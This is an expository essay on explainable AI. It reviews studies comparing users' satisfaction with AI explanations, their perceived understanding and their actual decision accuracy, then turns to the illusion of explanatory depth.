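# Perceived Understanding, Explanation Satisfaction and Decision Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decisions

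## What does it mean to say that an explanation helped?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system advises a person who then makes the choice, as happens in medicine, lending, hiring and the courts. Many of these systems reach their answers through calculations that no user could follow, so developers add explanations, meaning anything the system shows users about why it gave an answer. Much of the work in explainable AI, the field that designs and tests these explanations, has assumed that good explanations satisfy users and give them a sound picture of how the system works, and that users with a sound picture trust the system to the right degree and perform well with it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents these assumptions as a hypothesis. In later experiments, people have often reported that an explanation helped them when it left their decisions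 no more accurate.

Suppose an AI system scores a loan applicant as high risk and recommends refusal. The loan officer could act on the score alone, but the paper on the credit-risk prototype *CredWise* (2026) points out that a reviewer may also want to know why the score is high, which facts about the applicant raised it, and whether refusal fits the bank's lending policy. So the system also shows its reasons. The officer reads them, refuses the loan, and says afterwards that the explanation helped.

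Reasons of this kind come in several forms. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four of them on loan applications, with 288 online participants who mostly knew little about lending. Some participants saw highlighted factors, with a bar for each fact about the applicant whose length showed how strongly that fact pushed the AI towards acceptance or refusal. Some saw similar examples, the three earlier applications most like the current one, each with the AI's answer. Others saw a rule, an if-then statement that matches the AI's answer in at least 95% of the cases it covers. The rest saw counterfactuals, altered versions of the application that would have led the AI to the opposite answer. When the AI is a language model, the explanation is usually a written rationale, prose that the model produces about its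 own answer.

### What people report and what they can do

The officer's remark could be a report of a feeling or a claim about performance, and researchers measure the two in quite different ways.

Explanation satisfaction is how good, complete and useful a person says an explanation is. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their agreement with a list of statements, usually from 1 to 5. The version of the best-known questionnaire in *Features of Explainability* (2022) has eight statements, including "This explanation of how the app works seems complete." Another is about understanding how the app works, which is closer to perceived understanding, or how well a person says they understand the AI system or the subject. The two ideas overlap in the questionnaire because Hoffman and colleagues, who wrote the original, defined satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they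 understand.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that would justify that attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* and point out that people often trust systems that do not deserve it. Questionnaires measure trust with statements about confidence, safety and wariness. Researchers measure preference by asking people which of several designs they would rather use.

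Demonstrated understanding is what a person can do when tested. In the test materials of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people read about Alex, whose loan application fails because an AI gives him a credit score of 31, and look at a chart of the factors behind the score. They then say whether the score would rise or fall if Alex had more loans, which two factors mattered most, and what he could change to reach 50. Another question is whether a better record of on-time payment would also raise other applicants' scores, which identifies people who wrongly apply Alex's chart to everyone.

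A common test of this kind is forward simulation, in which people predict what the AI system will answer. It is a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real decision, and researchers disagree about how well such tasks predict real decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare perceived and demonstrated understanding in the same 200 people. Participants saw a jagged line with one stretch coloured, supposedly the part behind a simulated AI's decision, and predicted whether the AI would put the line in Class A or Class B. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then took a test on 20 more without it. The group whose colour covered exactly the right stretch predicted 69% of the AI's answers correctly. In that group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although fewer than 35% thought the explanations complete. For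 another group, the colour was shifted so that only 55% of it covered the right stretch. Its members predicted 52.5% of the answers correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 37% of them still said that they understood.

Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the AI's advice. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it because they have no better source. The experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measures reliance in the usual way. Participants first judge alone whether a loan applicant is creditworthy, then see the AI's advice with an explanation, and may change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a procedure with two or more steps in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The simplest measures are the share of final answers that match the AI's and, where the person first disagreed, the share of answers they switched.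 Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. That requires looking at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was correct, but not both, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts into four outcomes.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Overreliance |
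| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both equal 1. When the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI. Many studies nevertheless define overreliance broadly as accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, so they also count people who had made the same mistake unaided.

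Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct, measured against known answers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported it. Accuracy can differ widely between people who follow an AI equally often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two thirds of the recommendations from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. They get every decision right if they reject only the wrong recommendations, but a third right if they reject only correct ones.

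An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. Cau and Spano had one group decide with no AI and another see the AI's answer without an explanation, so readers can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the highlighted factors, yet counterfactuals seemed to raise accuracy. That gain is uncertain because its p-value of .015 missed their threshold of .01. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large in about 1.5% of such experiments.

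### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Ratings and test scores measure how an explanation affects the person who reads it, not whether it is true of the AI. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the AI's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that researchers did harm by confusing them.

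Suppose the loan officer's bank adds a second program, trained on reasons that officers wrote in the past, to explain the score in words. It produces "short credit history, large loan for this income", as a colleague would have, whatever the scoring model used. That explanation is plausible, but nothing ensures that it is faithful. Now suppose that, because of a quirk in the old records, the scoring model gives great weight to the day of the week an application arrived. A chart with one long bar beside "Tuesday" would be faithful, though any officer would find it absurd. It would also be more useful than the plausible explanation, because it gives the officer a reason to ignore the score.

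Written rationales from language models raise the same problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a model that solves 2x + 5 = 15 correctly and presents steps that make sense to a reader. It is hard to tell whether the model reached its answer by those steps. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers still rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions.

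Plausibility and faithfulness call for different tests. To measure plausibility, researchers ask people whether an explanation is convincing, or check how closely the words it highlights match the words that people would highlight, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. One test of faithfulness is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the AI's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human opinion out of faithfulness tests, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They worried that the worst case may be a convincing but unfaithful explanation, such as one that a judge takes for the model's real reasoning when it predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

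An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, but users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and do better than they would without the highlights. Better decisions therefore show that an explanation looked more convincing when the AI was right than when it was wrong, not that it was faithful.

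### How the AI's errors enter the total

That point has a simple arithmetical form. A person's accuracy with an AI is an average over the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong:

accuracy with AI = (share of cases where the AI is right × the person's accuracy on them) + (share of cases where the AI is wrong × the person's accuracy on them)

Here is an invented example. A bank's AI is right 80% of the time, and the bank tries two designs for its explanations.

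| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' average rating, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Officers' accuracy when the AI is right | 95% | 90% |
| Officers' accuracy when the AI is wrong | 25% | 55% |
| Overall decision accuracy | 81% | 83% |

Officers' overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81 with Design A and 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.72 + 0.11 = 0.83 with Design B. Officers prefer Design A but decide slightly less accurately with it. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would be right 80% of the time, only one percentage point less than with Design A.

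Officers are only two points more accurate overall with Design B than with Design A, but they are 30 points more accurate on the cases where the AI is wrong. In 100 decisions, officers with Design A make 19 mistakes, 15 of them from accepting a wrong recommendation. With Design B they make 17, nine from accepting wrong recommendations and eight from rejecting correct ones. The overall difference is small because the AI errs in only a fifth of the cases, and because officers with Design B are 5 points less accurate when the AI is right. The 30-point gain adds 6 points to overall accuracy, and the 5-point loss subtracts 4.

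Which design is better therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If officers behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly in 88% of cases with Design A and 86.5% with Design B. The designs would tie if the AI were right about 86% of the time. The choice of cases in an experiment also affects the comparison, because it changes how often the AI is right. Cau and Spano's AI was right on about 83% of applications in testing, but they deliberately chose eight for the study on which it was wrong three times, to see how far people would follow its mistakes. With that mix, Design A would score 69% and Design B 77%. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a bank may lose far more on a loan that defaults than on a good customer it turns away.

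## Do people decide better with the explanations they prefer?

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), real people made much the same choice as the fictional officers who preferred Design A. Participants judged photographs of meals with help from an AI, and most preferred the kind of explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Other results from the same experiments are more favorable to ratings. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, ratings and accuracy have more often been unrelated than opposed.

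### Judging the fat on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each. They used a simulated AI, which they set in advance to give wrong answers on the 4th, 7th, 11th, 16th, 22nd and 23rd plates, so it was right 75% of the time.

Everyone who saw explanations saw a different kind in each half of the session, in an order that varied from person to person. One kind gave examples, which were four photographs of other plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error to someone who looked closely. One list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and one set of examples showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce for a plate of churros with chocolate.

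In the first experiment, a forward simulation task, 183 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would answer. Afterwards, 62% said they would rather use the AI that gave examples, and 58% trusted that AI more. But participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation.

In the second experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether each plate passed the threshold, as users of such a system would. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no AI. The preference reversed, with 63% now preferring the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusting it more and 68% finding it more helpful. But they were better at overruling the AI's wrong answers when they had the examples.

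| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, after predicting the AI's answers | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy in predicting the AI's answers | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, after making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Later authors tend to cite the 15-point gap in the last row, which covers the quarter of plates where the AI was wrong. Over all the plates, accuracy works out to about 74% with examples (0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63) and about 73% with ingredient lists (0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48). Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall accuracy between the two. The 3-point gap in favour of lists when the AI was right may be chance. If it is real, lists would be the better choice for an AI that was right more than about 83% of the time.

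Ratings and accuracy agreed, however, when explanations were compared with no explanation. People who saw explanations of either kind decided correctly on 74% of plates, against 68% for people who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for people with no AI. On scales from 1 to 5, they also rated the AI higher than people who saw only its answers did, both for trust (3.56 against 3.17) and for helpfulness (3.78 against 3.26), and they were slightly more likely to say that they understood its recommendations. In this experiment, asking users whether to include an explanation would have given a designer the right answer, but asking which kind to include would have favored the one that made the AI's errors harder to notice.

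The group that saw answers without explanations had only 19 members, and the statistics comparing 74% with 68% seem to treat about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent evidence, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. The 15-point gap between examples and lists is more reliable, because the same 65 people saw both and the test compared each person with themselves. The no-AI group did worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, so it is a poor guide to what people can do unaided. The 74% is also no better than the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, which makes it less likely that the findings were due to chance. They did not test a real AI, or anyone with something at stake in the answer.

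### Preference and mental effort

Participants' preference flipped when only the question changed, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid mental effort when they can. In the forward simulation task, participants had to study the explanations to do well, so they noticed how much work each kind took. Most (61%) said the ingredient lists took more thinking, and they preferred the examples. In the decision task, participants could get through without reading the explanations. The researchers suspect that they found the lists too much trouble to check and accepted the AI's answer to save effort.

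That explains the overreliance better than the preference, since it's unclear why people would prefer lists they were avoiding. The researchers suggest that an AI may seem more competent when its explanations demand more thought, but they did not test this, and they report ratings of mental demand only for the forward simulation task. People may instead prefer the lists because a list of fatty ingredients looks like a complete reason that they can accept at a glance. In a later interview, a participant described something like this on seeing steak in a list: "Oh the AI knows more about steak fat than I do".

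The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to effort. In the forward simulation task, people saw the true fat content and the explanations did not reveal the AI's answer, whereas in the decision task the explanations stated it. Either difference could have affected which kind of explanation seemed more useful.

The interview came from a third study, in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. The researchers expected them to prefer ingredient lists, as the online participants had, but eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted the examples more and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking through each decision made people examine the explanations, so that it worked as a form of cognitive forcing and brought them closer to the people in the forward simulation task. That fits the effort account,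 though these 11 people might differ from online workers for other reasons too. It is harder to square with that account that they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they had examples, the reverse of what happened online, even though many said examples made errors easier to spot. Some did not notice that the plate differed from the four photographs beside it.

The later paper *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) supports part of the account. In its online experiment, people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, and many spent little time on the AI's explanation. People do skip explanations when the task allows it, but it is still unclear whether the effort of reading an explanation also determines how much people like it.

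### More confidence, the same accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues measured people's opinions at intervals or at the end of the session. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tracked confidence and accuracy through each decision to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Their 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual pattern puzzles with one panel missing and earned money for each correct answer. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

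| | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants' accuracy rose by nearly 13 points after they saw the AI's answer. Their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not change their accuracy. The researchers also found no benefit from the explanation on puzzles where the AI was wrong. When participants had first disagreed with the AI's wrong answer, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. The experiment had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so the extra look might account for some of the added confidence. With 27 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

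People find written rationales persuasive, so these might seem the most likely kind of explanation to help. Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn charts of highlighted factors into short stories, and general users found the story more convincing than the chart alone in 93% of cases. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such prose affects decision accuracy, with 320 online participants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, predicted from a short profile whether a school student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation. The researchers asked the model to write these explanations as plain reasons, in a persuasive style, or in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. One explanation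 in the propaganda style described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups. The researchers had expected plain explanations to leave it unchanged and persuasion to lower it. People followed the AI more often when they had a plain explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and persuasion did not increase this further. The propaganda version seemed to put some people off. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations reduced this difference.

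Marusich and colleagues asked participants how usable and persuasive they found the explanations but did not report the answers. Their experiment shows that fluent explanations can fail to improve decisions, but without those answers we can't tell whether participants liked the explanations that failed.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a kind of explanation that had already scored well helped readers with five tasks. A computer model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote an account of each forecast. In an earlier study, accounts of this kind had averaged between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The readers in the new experiments, which collected 2,730 judgments, were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two language models that wrote the accounts, so the results are at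 most a hint about human readers.

Accuracy did not reliably improve on any task. When the readers estimated how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time from the data alone and 39.2% with a written account as well. In another test the readers' confidence rose by a similar amount whether the account described the right week or a different one. (People, too, can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found in *Beyond Satisfaction*.)

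The accounts made readers worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered the records of past consumption for some weeks, so that winter looked low and summer looked high, and asked readers to say which forecasts were unreliable. Readers caught 15% of the unreliable forecasts with an account, compared with 30% without one. They also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts with an account, 98% against 95%. The accounts seem to have made readers more accepting of forecasts in general, much as explanations did for the people who worked with GPT-4o's predictions.

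### Why extra reliance does not add up to better decisions

If explanations make people follow an AI more, and the AI is right more often than they are, accuracy should rise, but it does not when people already follow most of the good advice or when the AI is not good enough. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI that was right only half of the time, so that effects in both directions could show. Its 200 participants judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with the AI's answer. About half of them also saw how much each fact about the car had counted towards the answer.

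People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent, meaning its reasoning seemed clearer to them. People who gave higher transparency ratings switched to the AI's answer more often, and this association was almost the same size for switches that corrected a mistake as for switches that created one. Over 12 cars, the average participant made 0.6 good switches and 1.0 bad ones, so seeing the AI's answers left them slightly worse off.

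In the researchers' statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer bad switches than people who trusted its competence and held it responsible for the outcome to the same degree. But people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust it more and hand it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more bad switches. The helpful effect was smaller than the harmful ones. These are correlations with a questionnaire that people filled in after the last car, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. For example, someone might well describe the AI as competent because they had just followed it several times.

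Ratings can also fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. Each agent's goal was to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. The researchers gave 100 people explanations of what an agent was doing and asked them to identify its goal, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing. Each person used four kinds of explanation and then rated them. The task tests demonstrated understanding rather than decisions made with an AI's advice.

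| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding, out of 5 | Rated ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Image marking what affected the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Participants rated the video highest and were most accurate with it. They rated the reward chart lowest but were second most accurate with it. They rated the sentence almost as highly as the video but did barely better than chance with it. Their confidence in individual answers was no better a guide to accuracy. With the video, people were generally right more often when they felt surer, but with the sentence, the 48 most confident answers were right 20.8% of the time.

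Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use self-reports to decide which explanations work. I also think the reward chart's second place overstates how well it worked. People did well with it mainly on the agent that was trying to lose, because that was the only goal with negative rewards, and were near chance on the other three goals.

 

In their experiment with coloured lines, Baer and colleagues found a similarly weak link between how people rated an explanation and what they learned from it. Participants' answers to five rating questions correlated strongly with one another, at between .65 and .83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. None of the five correlated above .24 with how accurately participants predicted the AI's answers.

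### When the favourite is also the best

The clearest case of agreement comes from Cohen and colleagues, who also tracked confidence through the visual puzzles. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either a rationale by the AI, a rationale by a human expert, or the probability that the AI gave to each option.

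| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | not reported |
| With the AI's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| With an expert's rationale | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 |

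Students who saw the AI's rationale were the most accurate, and they gave it the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, which they did by accepting more of its right answers and rejecting more of its wrong ones. This is unusual, since in most of the experiments above any extra reliance came with more mistakes.

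The team had run almost the same comparison on visual puzzles, with 100 students, and got a different result. The students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, but no form of explanation reliably improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer without one. They rated the probabilities clearer than the other aids. Accuracy was also highest with the probabilities, but the difference could be due to chance.

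Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit written questions. A reader can check the argument against the question's text to find where it fails, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes first. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different AI models, and the probabilities were less informative on the law questions, where the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Each group had 20 students, all from technical subjects. The result shows that ratings and accuracy can agree, but experiments that change one factor at a time are needed to determine when they do.

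### How common each pattern is

Together with Cau and Spano's loan experiment, these studies with human participants contain eleven comparisons between what people reported and how well they did.

| Comparison | What people reported | What happened to accuracy | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, plates where the AI was wrong | Preferred ingredient lists | Lower with lists | Opposed |
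| Cau and Spano, loans | Found counterfactuals harder to understand | Seemed higher with counterfactuals | Opposed, tentatively |
| Buçinca and colleagues, all plates | Preferred ingredient lists | No reliable difference | Unrelated |
| Buçinca and colleagues, predicting the AI | Preferred examples | No difference | Unrelated |
| Cohen and colleagues, step by step | More confident after explanation | No gain | Unrelated |
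| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Found probabilities clearer | No reliable difference | Unrelated |
| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | Found the AI more transparent | More good and more bad switches | Unrelated |
| Towers and colleagues, game agents | Varied ratings | Ratings a poor guide | Unrelated |
| Baer and colleagues, coloured lines | Varied ratings | Weak correlation | Unrelated |
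| Buçinca and colleagues, explanation or none | Trusted the AI more with explanations | Higher with explanations | Aligned |
| Cohen and colleagues, law questions | Rated the AI's rationale highest | Highest with that rationale | Aligned |

Seven of the eleven rows show the unrelated pattern, two the opposed and two the aligned. This count is only a rough guide. Four of the rows come from one pair of experiments, which showed all three patterns depending on the comparison. Also, "unrelated" often means that researchers found no difference in accuracy, and an experiment with 20 people per group can easily miss one. Some of those rows might show another pattern in a larger experiment.

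A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could answer this question better, but none seems to compare ratings with performance in the same experiments. Separate meta-analyses cover opinion and performance. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much users trust it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles and found that people given an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the answer alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

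A larger analysis is more favourable to explanations. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by about half a standard deviation, and the advantage was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Because the comparison is with unaided people, it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, whereas Haag's analysis can. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the result on explanations exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They left out papers that measured only people's experience of working with the AI, and Haag also analysed only performance.

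## Why do people overestimate how well they understand things?

In the experiment with coloured lines, more than a third of one group said they understood an AI whose answers they could predict barely better than chance. People similarly overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zippers. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works more deeply than one does. Researchers have since run their procedure on AI explanations, but the original work and most of the dispute about what it shows concern everyday things.

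### Rating a zipper, then explaining it

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then went through four steps:

1. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper, a can opener or a lock.
2. For four of the items, they wrote out how the item works, as a chain in which each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again.
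3. They answered a diagnostic question that they could get right only by knowing the mechanism, and rated themselves again. For a lock, such a question might be how to open it without the key.
4. They read an expert's account of the mechanism and rated themselves once more.

Most people got stuck when they had to write an explanation. Someone might write that pulling the slider up joins a zipper's teeth, but be unable to explain how the slider joins them or why they hold when the fabric pulls sideways.

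In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview by Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman put the average first rating at about the middle of the scale. So people claimed a reasonable, but not expert, understanding of zippers, and claimed less after trying to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite a calculation from two of the original studies that puts the drop at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. In their own experiment, 255 Colombian students rated their understanding of events in the country's recent history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla group, and then explained one of them. Ratings of that event fell by an average of 0.99 points.

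Rozenblit and Keil also used the same method to test knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as how to cook pasta, and stories such as film plots. According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. Much of the argument depends on this comparison, because if people simply overrated themselves at everything, or always gave a lower number when asked twice, their ratings of capitals and pasta should have fallen as far as their ratings of zippers.

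Expertise only partly protects people from overestimating their understanding. According to Gaviria and Corredor, earlier research found that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own degree, though not everyday topics. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists are prone to the illusion too, especially when a model predicts well. They cite Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly worked out which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. His verbal explanation, however, was mistaken and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

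### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil offered four reasons why people misjudge their grasp of mechanisms in particular.

People mistake what they can see for what they remember. A person looking at a bicycle can trace how the pedals turn the chain and the chain turns the wheel, and may take this for knowledge they will still have when the bicycle is gone, though much of it disappears. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes an earlier study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more of their parts in view.

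People also mistake knowing the names of parts, or what the parts do, for knowing how the mechanism works. Knowing a part's name makes them feel as if they have already begun to explain it. A driver may know that a car has brake pads and that the pads stop the wheels, but have no idea how pressing the pedal moves the pads.

Explanations have no clear end point. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru knows at once whether they have succeeded, but an explanation of why a car stops could end at the brake pads, at friction, or at the forces between molecules. Because there is always another level, people can't easily check whether their explanation is complete, and they may stop at the level they know and feel that they have finished.

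Finally, people rarely have to explain how things work. Most have retold the plot of a film and realized halfway through that they had forgotten part of it, but hardly anyone has had to explain a zipper, so they have no memory of failing to. Gaviria and Corredor's results fit this idea, since students who had taken university courses on Colombian history lowered their ratings by about half a point less than the others. Those students had probably written more explanations of historical events, but they also knew more history, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of knowledge.

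### Asking about the mechanism

The confusion between what a thing does and how it works is the easiest of these causes to test, because a researcher can change which of the two people have in mind. Zemla and Corral did this with photographs. They had 329 students rate how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler, a car and an air fryer, without asking them to explain anything. One group saw each device whole, and the other saw it opened up or taken apart. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 when the parts were exposed. Exposing the parts lowered the rating for every device except a spray bottle, where there was almost no difference.

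This seems to contradict the finding that people feel they understand devices with visible parts. Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may just be easier to understand. Their own experiment avoids this problem by showing the same device both ways. Its weakness is that a dismantled stapler contains pieces many people have never seen, so it is sensible for them to lower their ratings after seeing those pieces.

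Their second experiment therefore used no pictures. Before each rating, 381 students answered either a true-or-false question unrelated to the device or no question. Some questions were about purpose, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time, and others were about mechanism, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Ratings averaged 4.84 after questions about mechanism, 5.10 after questions about purpose and 5.11 with no question. The last two averages are nearly equal, so people may judge by default whether they know what a device is for. But ratings were only about a quarter of a point lower after the mechanism questions, which were also harder and may have lowered ratings by making people feel less competent.

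Wording has a similar effect. An earlier paper by Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Zemla found a smaller illusion when people were first asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, rather than how the pen works. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people claimed to understand a policy less well after explaining how it works, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it.

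Some of the drop in ratings in the original procedure may therefore come from people answering a different question the second time. They may first rate whether they know what a zipper is for and how to use one, and then, after writing about it, whether they know how it works. Zemla and Corral note, however, that the original participants had seen an example of a full mechanical explanation before their first rating. Those participants knew which kind of understanding the researchers meant but still judged the wrong kind, so they were mistaken about their own understanding rather than about the question.

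### Memory and hurried judgments

People rate their understanding in seconds, so they probably rely on quick signals such as how familiar the thing seems. Gaviria and Corredor expected these signals to matter more when people had less attention to spare. Half of their students had four seconds to make each first rating while remembering a pattern of four coloured squares and two nonsense syllables. The rest remembered a simpler pattern and had no time limit.

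The extra load did not reliably enlarge the illusion. The estimated difference was about a third of a point in the expected direction, with a p-value of .06. Within each group, students who did better on the memory tasks lowered their ratings less after explaining, with correlations of about −.25, which means that memory performance accounts for roughly 6% of the differences between people. Students also lowered their ratings less if they did well on a short test of problems with a tempting wrong answer. (Soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. The crackers cost 25 cents, not 50.)

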